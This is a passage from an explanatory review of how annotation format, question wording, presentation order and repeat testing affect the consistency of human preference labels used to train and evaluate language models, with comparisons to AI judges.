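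The items that raters disagreed on also differed by format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two ratings were at least three points apart, and few items were ambiguous in both formats (an overlap of 0.25, where 1 means the same items). A developer who discards ambiguous items would therefore discard different ones depending on the format. However, with only two raters per item, chance partly determines which items look ambiguous, so the overlap might have been low even if the researchers had used the same format twice.

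Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) reported a much larger mismatch in *Peering Through Preferences*. Their raters scored responses from 1 to 7 and, independently, chose between pairs of the same responses. Both sets of instructions mentioned accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. The scores and choices matched in only 40.6% of 500 comparisons.

Most of that disagreement involves ties. In 45% of comparisons, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. In another 14.2%, the higher-scoring response lost the direct comparison. Scores tie easily because two good answers may both deserve a 6, but a rater who sees them side by side will often find a reason to prefer one. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time.

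Raters using the same format did not agree much either. Bansal and colleagues compared one rater's choices with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one of the two labels was a tie, and got 62.7%. Scoring the match between formats in the same way gives

$$40.6\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 45.0\% = 63.1\%$$

which is almost identical. Chance alone would give roughly 55%. The raters were judging responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, and the pairs on which the formats disagreed were also closer in perceived quality. The 60% figure is therefore better evidence that these labels were noisy than that scores and choices measure different things.

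It is also unclear which kinds of response each format favours. According to the paper's abstract, raters scored denser responses higher but favoured accuracy when choosing between responses. In one of the paper's worked examples, however, raters who chose between responses preferred the dense one, while raters who gave scores marked it down. A consistent bias would matter most for training, but these explanations do not establish one.

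### When the test uses the same format as the training

Bansal and colleagues then trained two reward models, one on scores and one on choices, using labels from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of people. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses to each new instruction, and each reward model picked the best. Human raters compared these picks with an older OpenAI model's answers on 553 instructions.

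When raters chose directly between responses, unselected Alpaca responses won 33.9% of the time. Selecting responses with the score-trained reward model raised this to 39.2%, and selecting them with the choice-trained model raised it to 45.1%. When raters gave scores instead, the gains over unselected responses were 5.0 points for the score-trained model and 4.3 points for the choice-trained one. The choice-trained model therefore had a clear advantage only when raters chose directly.

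The researchers describe this as evaluation favouring whichever model learned from the same format, but the evidence supports that for only one format. When raters gave scores, the score-trained model led by 0.7 points over 553 instructions, which is well within sampling error, so there is no good evidence that it was better. A team that trains and tests with the same format could still overestimate its improvement, and would see this only by also testing with another format.

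Some developers collect both scores and comparisons. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model, describes how raters first score each response from 1 to 5, can then mark common faults, and finally choose between the responses on a five-option scale that includes a tie. Cohere used this process to compare finished models. Because the scores come first, a rater who has just given a 4 and a 3 will probably choose the response with the 4. The two answers are therefore less independent than those in the experiments above, and their agreement would be weak evidence about whether format matters.

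### A new interface for comparing summaries

Better tools do not necessarily produce more consistent labels, at least at first. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) worked with six trained raters at Google who had judged summaries for at least six months. In the original interface, raters picked the best of five summaries. The researchers asked the raters what they disliked about it, then built an interface with more readable text and a tool that highlighted every occurrence of a selected word in the article and its summaries.

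Average kappa between raters fell from 0.59 to 0.46. Highlighting may not have caused the drop, because the task changed as well. In the new interface, raters ranked as many of the top summaries as they wished instead of choosing one. They were also new to this interface, after months of practice with the old one. Kappa recovered to 0.52 in the last 100 annotations, which suggests that some of the drop came from unfamiliarity.

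All six raters said the highlighting tool was useful, but one never used it and another highlighted 509 words. Gooding and colleagues suggest that people may feel obliged to praise a tool designed by their employers. If so, asking raters whether an interface helps them is a poor substitute for recording how they use it.

### Changing only the question

The experiments that come closest to testing preference wording use a computer game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the rules of a delivery game, in which a vehicle gains and loses points as it crosses a grid towards a goal, and then had them compare pairs of short paths. Participants were stating real preferences, but the paths were very different from written responses, and participants had learned exactly how many points everything was worth.

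There are at least two sensible ways to compare such paths. *Partial return* is the total number of points collected along the path. *Regret* measures how far the vehicle's moves fell short of the best ones available. The researchers illustrate the difference with a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is a poor decision either way. A learning algorithm designed for one standard can lead to wrong conclusions if people judge by the other.

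In the wording experiment, nine people answered each version of the question:

- "Which path do you prefer?" was the neutral version.
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to encourage judgement by partial return.
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to encourage judgement by regret.

The question about outcomes shifted preferences slightly but significantly towards partial return, while the question about decision-making produced a slight, non-significant shift towards regret. The significance test treated each preference as a separate observation, but each group's preferences came from only nine people, so one or two unusual participants could have produced a difference of this size.

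The researchers then added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place on the grid, and recruited ten people per question. They hoped that "Which path do you prefer to start with?" would make people consider where each path was likely to leave them. The question had no significant effect in that direction, but it unintentionally moved preferences significantly towards regret.

Even small changes in preferences affected what an algorithm learned. In the game without tunnels, the algorithm more often learned to play almost perfectly from answers to either reworded question, provided it assumed that people had judged by the standard the question was meant to encourage. In the game with tunnels, the results were mixed.

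Teaching people the standard worked better than rewording the question. In a separate experiment with ten people per group, participants learned to calculate partial return or regret and practised with feedback. Their preferences then followed that standard much more clearly. When participants learned the standard in one game and applied it in another, those taught partial return still followed it, but those taught regret, which is harder to calculate, did no better than people without the training. The regret group also reported more trouble focusing. The researchers suspect that the training tired them, so longer instructions may also tire annotators.

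Raters' answers may also depend on what they think the labels are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and others in which people changed their answers when they thought a machine would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach the machine a norm they approved of. Telling raters that their labels will train a chatbot could have a similar effect.

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned raters of model responses to different wordings of "helpful", "harmless" or "better". The gap is surprising because these words appear in the instructions behind some of the best-known preference data, and a developer could test their effect cheaply by showing the same pairs to several groups of raters and changing only the key word. Ghafouri and colleagues report a small survey on framing, but it reworded the prompt that participants were judging,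 not the question they were asked about it.

### When a changed answer is correct

Before treating a wording effect as a fault in the labels, a developer needs to know whether the two wordings mean the same thing. Someone who says they would forbid an advertisement under one wording and allow it under the other has contradicted themselves. But someone can consistently say that a path had the better outcome and reflected worse decision-making, since a gambler can make a bad bet and win.

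In the bread example, a rater might choose the long, friendly response when asked "Which answer would you enjoy reading more?" and the short, correct one when asked "Which answer would help more?" Both labels could accurately record what the rater thought, and they would cause a problem only if the developer mixed them in training.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that dataset builders should decide in advance whether they want to record raters' own opinions or have raters apply a rule. They illustrated the difference with 60 people, randomly divided into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts:

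| What raters received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking raters to apply criteria instead of their personal feelings did not, on its own, make them agree more. Raters given the short definition disagreed about much the same posts as raters asked for their personal feelings. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance fall back on their own opinions, even when the question sounds official. This is relevant to preference instructions that name a criterion such as helpfulness without explaining how to weigh it against others, although the experiment used classification labels.

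Raters with detailed guidelines agreed closely because they were largely applying someone else's views instead of their own, so their high agreement does not mean that their labels were more accurate. Such labels suit a company that wants its content policy enforced, but not a researcher who wants to know what the public finds hateful.

Asking whether something breaks a rule can also produce different labels from asking about the facts the rule is based on. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that people labelled the same objects differently depending on which question they were asked. They also found that training a model on the factual labels and then using it to judge violations introduced a notable error. For chatbot responses, a similar pair of questions would be "Does this answer contain medical advice?" and "Does this answer break the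 rule against giving medical advice?" The findings suggest that inferring answers to the second question from answers to the first could introduce errors.

Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues (2023), in *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations*, compared two ways of asking crowdworkers how neighbouring sentences are connected, for example as cause and result. One group inserted a linking word such as "consequently", and another turned one sentence into a question that the other answered. Across 1,200 pairs of sentences, each task steered people towards some relations and away from others, though part of the difference may be due to the tasks having different crowdworkers. If the tasks caused the difference, it is a distortion, because both were meant to reveal the same relation, but neither task is obviously the faulty one. The researchers found benefits in collecting labels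 with both.

*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) tests how much a change in an instruction's meaning affects the labels that language models give to news articles and other texts. The researchers change only the definition in the instruction and count how many labels change. They also paraphrase the instruction without changing its meaning to find the "paraphrase floor", the amount of change that wording alone produces. Only a change well above that floor suggests that the model is responding to the new definition. The same method would work for testing how human raters respond to different definitions of "helpful".

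Consistency checks cannot show whether raters understand an instruction the same way. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could pass a consistency check by giving the same label every time they saw a pair, even though the three were answering different questions. If raters disagree because they read the word differently, the remedy is a clearer instruction. Some researchers propose handling sincere disagreements by training separate models for people with different values, but in this case that would preserve a misunderstanding.

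### How people and language models compare

AI feedback has these problems too. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the 3,000 tweets from the five-layout experiment to seven language models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4 and Llama 4. They varied whether the model answered the two questions together or separately, whether it saw one tweet at a time or six, and whether it had to state its confidence. Questions asked together could come in either order, which made twelve designs in total. The definitions and basic instructions stayed the same, so the experiment measured the effects of format but not of wording.

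A model that labelled the tweets again under the same design gave very similar answers, with a median kappa of 0.91, but the median fell to 0.76 when the design changed. Consistent labels across repeated runs of an AI judge are therefore no evidence that the labels would stay the same under a different layout.

To compare models with people, the researchers measured how far the share of positive labels varied between designs. They left out the designs that asked for confidence, because the human raters had not given any. The standard deviations were:

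| | People | Language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 3.3 points | 4.6 points | 1.4 |
| Hate speech | 2.7 points | 5.1 points | 1.9 |

The models varied more than the people, but the two sets of results are not fully comparable. People and models worked under different sets of designs, and no human rater labelled six tweets at once. More importantly, each human figure averages about 180 people, so one person's unusual reaction to a layout hardly affects it, while each model's figure includes that model's own reaction. The results show that a single model was less steady than a crowd, but not that it was less steady than a typical person. The comparison still applies directly to a developer who replaces a crowd with one AI judge.

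The variation among people was large enough to matter on its own. Reiter and colleagues' figures imply that a margin of error for the share of offensive tweets, if calculated only from the number of tweets, would be too narrow by a factor of nearly four because it would ignore the choice of layout.

Asking about hate speech and offensive language together had opposite effects on people's and models' offensive-language labels. Putting both questions on one screen, with hate speech first, reduced the share of tweets that people labeled offensive by about 6 points. For models, asking both together raised that share by 1.1 points in the same order and by 2.7 points when offensive language came first. The models also differed from one another when shown six tweets at a time, with three labeling more tweets as hate speech and four labeling fewer. A layout that works well for human raters may therefore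 need separate testing on any model that replaces them. Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two reasonable designs on the same items for each model.

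## Tests of presentation order

Developers must choose which response to show first in each pair and the order in which raters see the pairs. Several studies have tested whether a response's position affects how people compare chatbot answers, but their designs differ so much that their results look contradictory. The evidence on the effects of item order comes from other tasks, mainly labelling tweets and scoring translations.

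### Counting wins in each slot

The simplest check is to count how often the response in each position wins. NVIDIA's follow-up to HelpSteer2, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), reports that Response 2 won 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%, a gap of 5.1 percentage points. Three to five raters judged each pair. They could not choose a tie, but the researchers averaged the three most similar labels, and the average was a tie in the remaining 22% of tasks. Most of the gap came from slight preferences, which favored Response 2 in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%, a difference of 3.7 points.

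The researchers suggest that the response raters read last may have made a stronger impression (a recency effect), or that stronger models may have written Response 2 more often, in which case the raters were right to prefer it. Win counts cannot distinguish these explanations because the two slots contained different responses. If recency explained the whole gap, it would add roughly 0.13 to the second slot's log-odds of winning, close to the illustrative bonus of 0.1 used earlier for the first slot.

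Raters also scored each response for helpfulness before choosing. Like the preferences, these scores favoured Response 2, which scored higher in 39.3% of tasks, compared with 33.9% for Response 1. Although each score concerns a single response, the same people gave the scores and the preferences with both responses in front of them. Recency could therefore have influenced both, so the scores are not clear evidence for the second explanation.

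Counts of how often people pick the first option can mislead when the order is not random, as an example from outside preference labelling shows. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answering multiple-choice questions picked the first option 20.9% of the time when the options came in random order, a little below the 25% expected by chance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the interface always put the correct answer first, and people picked it 38.2% of the time. Many of them presumably knew the answer, so the second figure alone does not show that people favour the first option.

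### The same pair in both orders

Showing a pair twice, with the responses swapped the second time, removes this problem. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tried this with 75 crowdworkers. Each worker judged 15 pairs of answers to one question, plus the same 15 pairs reversed, in a single task. They had to choose the answer that was more coherent and better matched a reference answer, and could not declare a tie. On average, they chose the answer in the same position both times for 20% of pairs.

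That figure sounds like a sizeable position effect, but a worker who tossed a coin would choose the first slot twice for about 25% of pairs and the second slot twice for another 25%. Ordinary inconsistency produces both kinds of reversal equally often, so only the difference between them measures the position effect:

$$P(\text{first slot twice}) - P(\text{second slot twice}) = P(\text{A wins when first}) - P(\text{A wins when second})$$

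In the earlier example, raters prefer Response A 62.4% of the time when it comes first and 57.6% when it comes second. If a rater judges the two showings independently, they will choose the first slot twice for 26% of such pairs and the second slot twice for 22%. The preferred response therefore changes between showings for nearly half of the pairs, even though position shifts the preference rate by less than five points.

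Koo and colleagues report only the larger of the two shares for people, so the other could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. If it was also 20%, there was no average position effect, and the workers were just inconsistent. Someone who ignores position and picks the better answer 72% of the time would produce exactly this result, because 0.72 × 0.28 is about 0.20. If the other share was close to zero, position changed the workers' preferences by nearly 20 points. The experiment is good evidence that people reverse between 20% and 40% of their choices in this kind of task, but weak evidence about why. (AI judges overlap with this range: four of them chose the same slot in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026).)

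People seem far more consistent in *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), which compared 30 language models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers working on smartphones chose the better of two answers or called a tie, then recorded a spoken reason. About 2,000 comparisons, 10% of the total, were repeated with the answers in reverse order. The verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average, and the researchers concluded that position bias was very low.

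Each verdict was the majority vote of three raters, and it is unclear from the description of the test whether the same three saw both copies. In the published figures, any two raters agreed about 70% of the time. Ignoring ties, two separate panels with that level of agreement would reach the same majority verdict on at most about 84% of pairs, and on fewer if some pairs were much harder than others. Ties could raise the figure somewhat. A result above 90% therefore suggests that many raters saw both copies, and some may have remembered their first answer, particularly after explaining it aloud.

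### Why the results differ

These three studies measured different things. The HelpSteer2-Preference figure is a net lean, in which reversals in opposite directions cancel, while the figure from Koo and colleagues counts reversals by individuals. *PARIKSHA* counts reversals by panels, which misses some individual reversals because a vote that changes from 3–0 to 2–1 gives the same verdict.

Whether raters can call a tie also matters. Position probably has the most influence when two responses are nearly equal, and the HelpSteer2-Preference gap hints at this because it is concentrated in slight preferences. A rater who calls such a pair a tie in both orders counts as consistent, but one who must choose may pick whichever answer they read first or last. The *PARIKSHA* raters also spent about five minutes on each item, which may have made them more careful.

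High consistency alone does not rule out a position effect. If 8% of verdicts changed after the swap and every change favoured the first slot, position would shift preferences by eight points. The better evidence in *PARIKSHA* is that raters showed no particular preference for either slot overall, with each model appearing equally often in both. This makes a large average effect unlikely for those raters, although opposite biases in a few of them could still cancel out.

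A more informative experiment would have each rater judge some pairs twice in the same order and others once in each order. The effect of order would be how much more often raters changed their preference when the order was swapped than when it stayed the same.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) provides the clearest recent measurement of how position affects human judgement. People judged which of two sides in a debate was right, and the researchers balanced which side spoke first. Judges chose correctly 63% of the time when the side defending the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. These figures imply that the first speaker won about 61% of the time. The gap was wider, at 75% against 32%, in a small group of 72 judgements without any added attempt to exploit the judges' biases.

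An advantage this large would seriously damage preference labels, but debates are a poor guide to the size of the effect in preference labeling. The first speaker in a debate can set the terms to which the second responds, whereas two chatbot answers do not respond to each other. Raters can also usually look back at the first answer after reading the second. Still, the result shows that order can strongly influence people even when they are trying to find the truth, not just when they are expressing a preference.

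Researchers who look for position effects in public datasets first need to know whether the responses are in the order that raters saw. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, combined three sets of human preferences and randomly assigned the responses in each pair to A and B. This was reasonable for comparing human and AI judges, but it guarantees that preferences split roughly evenly between A and B, even if raters favored one position.

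### Early and late in a batch

Sequence effects are harder to test because so much changes during a session. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) used data from the experiment in which raters labelled 3,000 tweets in five layouts, producing 44,550 labels for hate speech and as many for offensive language. The researchers had randomly assigned the tweets to batches of 50 and shuffled each batch, so the share labelled hateful or offensive should have been about the same at every position.

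Raters became less likely to label tweets as hate speech or offensive language as they worked through a batch. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled hate speech and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive language. Adjusting for differences between raters, layouts or batches, one at a time, barely changed the estimates.

Beck and colleagues suggest that fatigue or boredom may be the main cause of the decline, partly because it did not vary between layouts in any way their theories of context could explain. The decline was statistically significant in five of the ten combinations of layout and question, and those five declines did not differ reliably from one another. Raters who answered both questions on one screen clicked through 50 screens, while the others clicked through 100, yet the researchers found no meaningful difference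 between the two groups. If fatigue was the cause, it apparently came from the number of tweets rather than the amount of clicking.

The later labels included fewer positives, but the study had no answer key, so they could be either less or more accurate than the earlier ones. Raters may have applied the definition of hate speech more strictly as they gained practice, or they may have become used to abusive language and stopped noticing milder cases.

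A more basic weakness of the design is that all 15 raters who labelled a batch saw it in the same random order. There were 60 batches, so only 60 tweets ever appeared in fiftieth place, and nobody judged any of them earlier. If one of these tweets received few offensive labels, the raters may have been tired, the previous tweet may have been so vile that this one seemed harmless, or the tweet may simply have been mild. The labels cannot show which explanation is right, because the tweet's position, neighbours and content never varied independently.

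The shared order also makes the decline look more certain than it is. The reported standard errors are about what we would get by treating all 44,550 labels as independent, but 15 people judging the same tweet will tend to agree. The design effect introduced earlier gives a sense of the problem. If the labels for a tweet have a correlation of 0.4 (an illustrative value),

$$D = 1 + (15-1)\times 0.4 = 6.6$$

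and the true standard errors are about 2.6 times as large, since 2.6 is the square root of 6.6. The decline in offensive labels would then be about 2.2 standard errors from zero, instead of 5.6, and the decline in hate speech labels only about 1.5. On this reading, the first is moderately good evidence of a real change during a batch and the second could easily be chance.

Giving each rater a separate random order would solve much of this. The same tweet would appear early for some raters and late for others, and after a mild tweet for some and a vile one for others. Researchers could then compare labels for the same tweet across positions and preceding tweets, so differences between tweets would not affect the comparison. They would still need something else, such as rest breaks at random points, to tell fatigue from practice, because both build up as raters work through a batch.

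### How one item affects the next

In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) studied sequence effects from one item to the next and described three ways they could happen.

In a **contrast effect**, a rater's judgement shifts away from the previous item. A rater who has just read a superb translation may give a decent one 50 out of 100, although it would have earned 60 on its own. In **assimilation**, the judgement shifts towards the previous item. The same decent translation might get 70 because the rater starts from the high score they have just given and adjusts too little. In the **gambler's fallacy**, a rater who has answered "yes" several times in a row may feel that a "no" is due.

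To detect these effects, the researchers tried to predict each label from the one before it, while allowing for the right answer:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{t-1} + \beta_2\,\text{Gold}_t + \text{noise}$$

$Y_t$ is a rater's label for the current item, $Y_{t-1}$ is their previous label, and $\text{Gold}_t$ is the current item's reference answer, usually from experts. If the previous item has no influence, $\beta_1$ should be zero. A positive value suggests assimilation, while a negative value suggests contrast or the gambler's fallacy. For yes-or-no labels, the same sum predicts the log-odds of a "yes".

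$\beta_1$ was negative in both yes-or-no tasks. Raters decided whether one sentence followed from another in the first task, and which of two events happened first in the second. Among raters who were right at least 60% of the time, $\beta_1$ was −0.17 for the sentences and −0.57 for the events. If such a rater had a 50% chance of giving an answer after the opposite one, their chance of giving it after the same answer would be 46% in the first task and 36% in the second. The gambler's fallacy seems the more natural explanation for the events, since it is hard to see how one pair of events could make the next pair look reversed.

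Machine translation scores showed the opposite effect. Raters used a slider from 0 to 100 to judge how well each translation preserved the meaning of a reference sentence. The more reliable raters had a $\beta_1$ of 0.03, a small but statistically significant amount of assimilation, while those whose work failed the quality checks had a $\beta_1$ of 0.19. In a fourth dataset, where raters scored news headlines for several emotions, the more reliable raters showed no significant effect. Mathur and colleagues suggest that this may be because six other scores came between one anger score and the next, or because the dataset was too small.

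Assimilation also weakened as the better raters worked through their 100 translations. Their $\beta_1$ fell from 0.044 in the first third to 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. The researchers think that people were still working out how to use the scale at the start. If tired raters had increasingly copied their previous score, we would expect $\beta_1$ to rise. Unlike the tweet experiment, this result shows that labels from early in a session are not always the cleanest.

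Averaging several raters helped surprisingly little. Translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one when one rater's scores were used, and 0.12 higher when 15 raters' scores were averaged. As in the tweet experiment, all the raters saw the items in the same order, so their errors went in the same direction. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the translations that happened to follow good ones may really have been better. But the reference scores for this task were the raters' own averages, which would contain any shared bias, so the $\beta_1$ of 0.03 may be too low.

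None of these tasks used preference labels, and the effects may not carry over equally. Contrast is likely to be a bigger problem for scores than for choices, because if a superb pair of responses makes the next two look worse by the same amount, the rater's choice between them should not change. The gambler's fallacy could affect choices directly, since a rater who has picked the left-hand response five times in a row may feel that it is time to pick the right-hand one. Earlier pairs may also change what a rater looks for, so that someone who has just caught the boiling water in the bread example checks the next pair more carefully for errors than for tone.

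A rater's own account supports this last idea. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had people score 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Two of them rescored some of the texts months later. In an interview, one said that after several subjective texts in a row, they might have begun looking for signs of objectivity without realising it, and so scored the next texts as more objective. The rater was describing a contrast effect. This is only an impression, and people are often wrong about what influences them, but it suggests that earlier items can change what raters notice as well as the standard they apply.

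Each of the Estonian raters saw the texts in a different random order, so they judged the same text after reading different ones. Gailit and colleagues point out that this may explain part of the disagreement between raters.

### What random order fixes

Showing replies in random order balances out position bias on average, but doesn't remove it from individual labels. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports a similar problem in an AI evaluator, which still preferred the first reply in 75.8% of pairs after being trained with the replies in random order. Among human raters, the remaining bias acts as noise and lowers agreement.

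To reduce sequence effects, each rater needs a separate random order. If researchers shuffle a batch once and show it to everyone, as in the tweet and translation experiments, every rater sees each item next to the same neighbours. With separate orders, as Mathur and colleagues recommend, one rater sees an item after a good translation and another after a bad one, so the errors partly cancel. Averaging shrinks independent errors by the square root of the number of raters, so the typical shift in an average of 15 raters should be about a quarter of the shift in one rater's scores.

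Neighbouring labels from the same rater still depend on one another. When they err in the same direction, a long session contains less information than the number of labels suggests. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of $\rho$, which fades steadily over longer gaps, the average of $n$ labels is about as precise as the average of

$$n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. For 100 translation scores, taking $\beta_1$ as a rough estimate of $\rho$, that is about 94 for the reliable raters and 68 for those who failed the quality checks. Contrast has the opposite effect on the average, because an error in one direction tends to be followed by an error in the other.

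Random order also cannot correct a change that affects everything a rater labels. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, one of two raters labelled 5.6% of recent items "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so tiredness during a session is unlikely to explain the increase. Because the items came in random order, the change affected all groups of papers alike, and comparisons between groups remained fairly reliable. However, the overall share of items labelled annoying was unreliable because it depended on when the rater did the work.

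Randomising presentation order can still leave the analysed part of a dataset unbalanced. *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence, randomised which of two persuaders came first, but the correct answer happened to be second in most of the items given to human raters. The paper warns that the raters' apparent lean towards the second persuader may partly reflect correct answers. Developers can avoid this problem by showing each pair in both orders equally often.

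Some preference tasks cannot be fully shuffled. When raters continue a conversation from the response they chose, as Anthropic's did in 2022, each comparison depends on the previous one, and its place in the conversation is part of what the rater is judging. A developer can only randomise the positions of the two responses at each turn, vary the order of whole conversations between raters, and record both. LMArena's 2025 release has most of the information needed to test for order effects in real preference votes.

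## How often the same rater gives the same answer twice

When a rater compares the same two responses on Monday and again on Thursday and picks a different one, something other than the text must have affected at least one of the choices. The cause could be tiredness, the previous item, a passing mood or the lack of a firm view. Repeated comparisons do not show which of these was responsible, but they do put an upper limit on the combined effect, since none of these factors would be changing the answers of a rater who always made the same choice.

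### What a repeat can measure

Suppose a rater chooses Response A with probability $p$, averaged over all the states they work in, and that their state on one occasion has no bearing on their state on the next. The chance that they give the same label twice is

$$P(\text{same label}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

When $p$ is 0.8, the repeat rate is 68%, regardless of why the rater's answers vary. One rater might prefer A 80% of the time at any hour. Another might choose A every time when rested and 60% of the time when tired, and spend half their working time in each state. Both would repeat 68% of their labels. A repeat rate of 68% is therefore equally consistent with tiredness shifting a preference by as much as 40 percentage points and with tiredness having no effect.

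Researchers could tell these two raters apart by recording whether each was rested or tired when labeling. The rater sensitive to tiredness would repeat 76% of labels when in the same state both times, but only 60% when rested one time and tired the other.

Asking a rater the same question twice doesn't reveal an influence that is present both times. In the bread example, a rater who works only late shifts might overlook the boiling water twice and choose the long list both times, which would count as perfect consistency. Raters may also repeat their earlier answer from memory if the gap between the two is short, or have changed their minds for good reasons if it is long.

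Stable group results are weak evidence that individual raters are consistent. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human preference data into random halves and compared the results. The reliability was 0.975 for answers with labelled adverts and 0.966 for answers without labels, where 1 means a perfect match between halves. These figures could be this high even if individual raters often contradicted themselves, because random inconsistencies average out within each half. Both halves also used the same interface and instructions, so a bias from either would appear in both.

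### Preferences repeated after three days

The most direct evidence on preference labels comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026). Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. A model wrote both answers, one with access to stored facts about the participant and one without. Three days later, ten participants returned and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

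Raters preferred the same response both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had originally called one response "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". The other 32% of all comparisons could include moves to the scale's "about the same" option as well as reversals.

Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the margin of error on the 68% would be about 11 points either way, and comparisons by the same person probably aren't independent. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be chance. The researchers still considered slight preferences too inconsistent and tested their models only on strong ones.

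Their own reward model predicted 72.8% of those strong preferences, which is very close to the 73.9% that people repeated. This might suggest that the model had got as good as the labels allow, but the repeat rate alone can't settle that. If people wavered equally on every pair, each choice would match their usual preference about 85% of the time, and a model that knew the usual preference would score 85%. If they were certain about some pairs and tossed a coin on the rest, no model could beat 74%. (Both figures ignore ties.)

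More repeats of each item would help distinguish these cases. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) collected them for a different kind of choice, in which participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. They tested 30 people and then 82 others, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeatedly showed six pairs of patients among dozens of new ones, and disguised the repetition by varying which side each patient appeared on and the order of the patients' details.

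In the second experiment, participants made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on average for pairs where nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and 86% to 88% of the time for pairs that divided them. People therefore changed their answers mostly on hard choices. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 68% above, because they measure how often someone makes their usual choice. A person who does so 86% of the time would give the same answer on two random occasions about 76% of the time.

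Carelessness is unlikely to explain much of this wavering. The researchers discarded sessions in which someone failed an attention check. In the second experiment, participants also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases. Answers were less stable on pairs that people found difficult or took longer to decide. A kidney choice takes a few seconds and involves four or five listed facts, so we can infer little from these experiments about how often raters would waver between two long answers. But we should expect those raters to waver most on close calls as well.

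### Ratings repeated in one sitting

Raters look far steadier in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Eight people rated the similarity of pairs of chatbot responses from 1 to 5, first overall and then, a day later, separately for meaning and form. In each round, each person saw three pairs again with the responses in reverse order, which gave 24 repeats for each kind of rating. No rating changed by more than one point.

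Much of the contrast comes from how stability is measured. Raters gave exactly the same score in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. The rate for overall similarity, 67%, is almost the same as the repeat rate for preferences. Counting a one-point change as stable raises all three to 100%. On a preference scale, a one-point change can turn a slight preference into a tie, which matters more for training than a change from "clearly similar" to "nearly identical".

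The task was also different because the raters judged similarity, which does not depend on which item comes first. A habit of favouring the first item would therefore not necessarily change the rating when the order is reversed. The raters did not have to decide whether accuracy matters more than warmth.

Both rounds of rating also took only about an hour in total, with at least 12 items, or roughly nine minutes at the average pace, between each original and its repeat. A rater's sleep, mood and time of day would have been nearly the same both times, so the experiment could not have detected their influence. The raters may also have remembered some pairs. With only 24 repeats, the true share of larger changes could still be as high as 12%.

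When the same person scored a pair twice, the two scores were always within one point of each other. Scores from different people were that close in 78% to 84% of comparisons. This suggests that some of the disagreement between raters reflected differences in how they judged similarity, and that these differences were stable over at least a few minutes.

When a rater gives a different answer the second time, the change can also be an improvement. When two of the raters in the Estonian study described earlier rescored 250 texts for subjectivity, their new scores correlated more with each other (0.678) than either rater's new scores did with that rater's old ones. They may have understood the scale better the second time. But Gailit and colleagues had selected many of the texts because the original scores were far apart. Unusually large disagreements tend to shrink on a second attempt because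 some were accidental, so part of the convergence would have happened without any improvement.

### When there may be no preference to repeat

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers to some of them correlated only weakly. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preference datasets contain them too, and that developers should check whether a label reflects any preference before deciding how to combine it with others.

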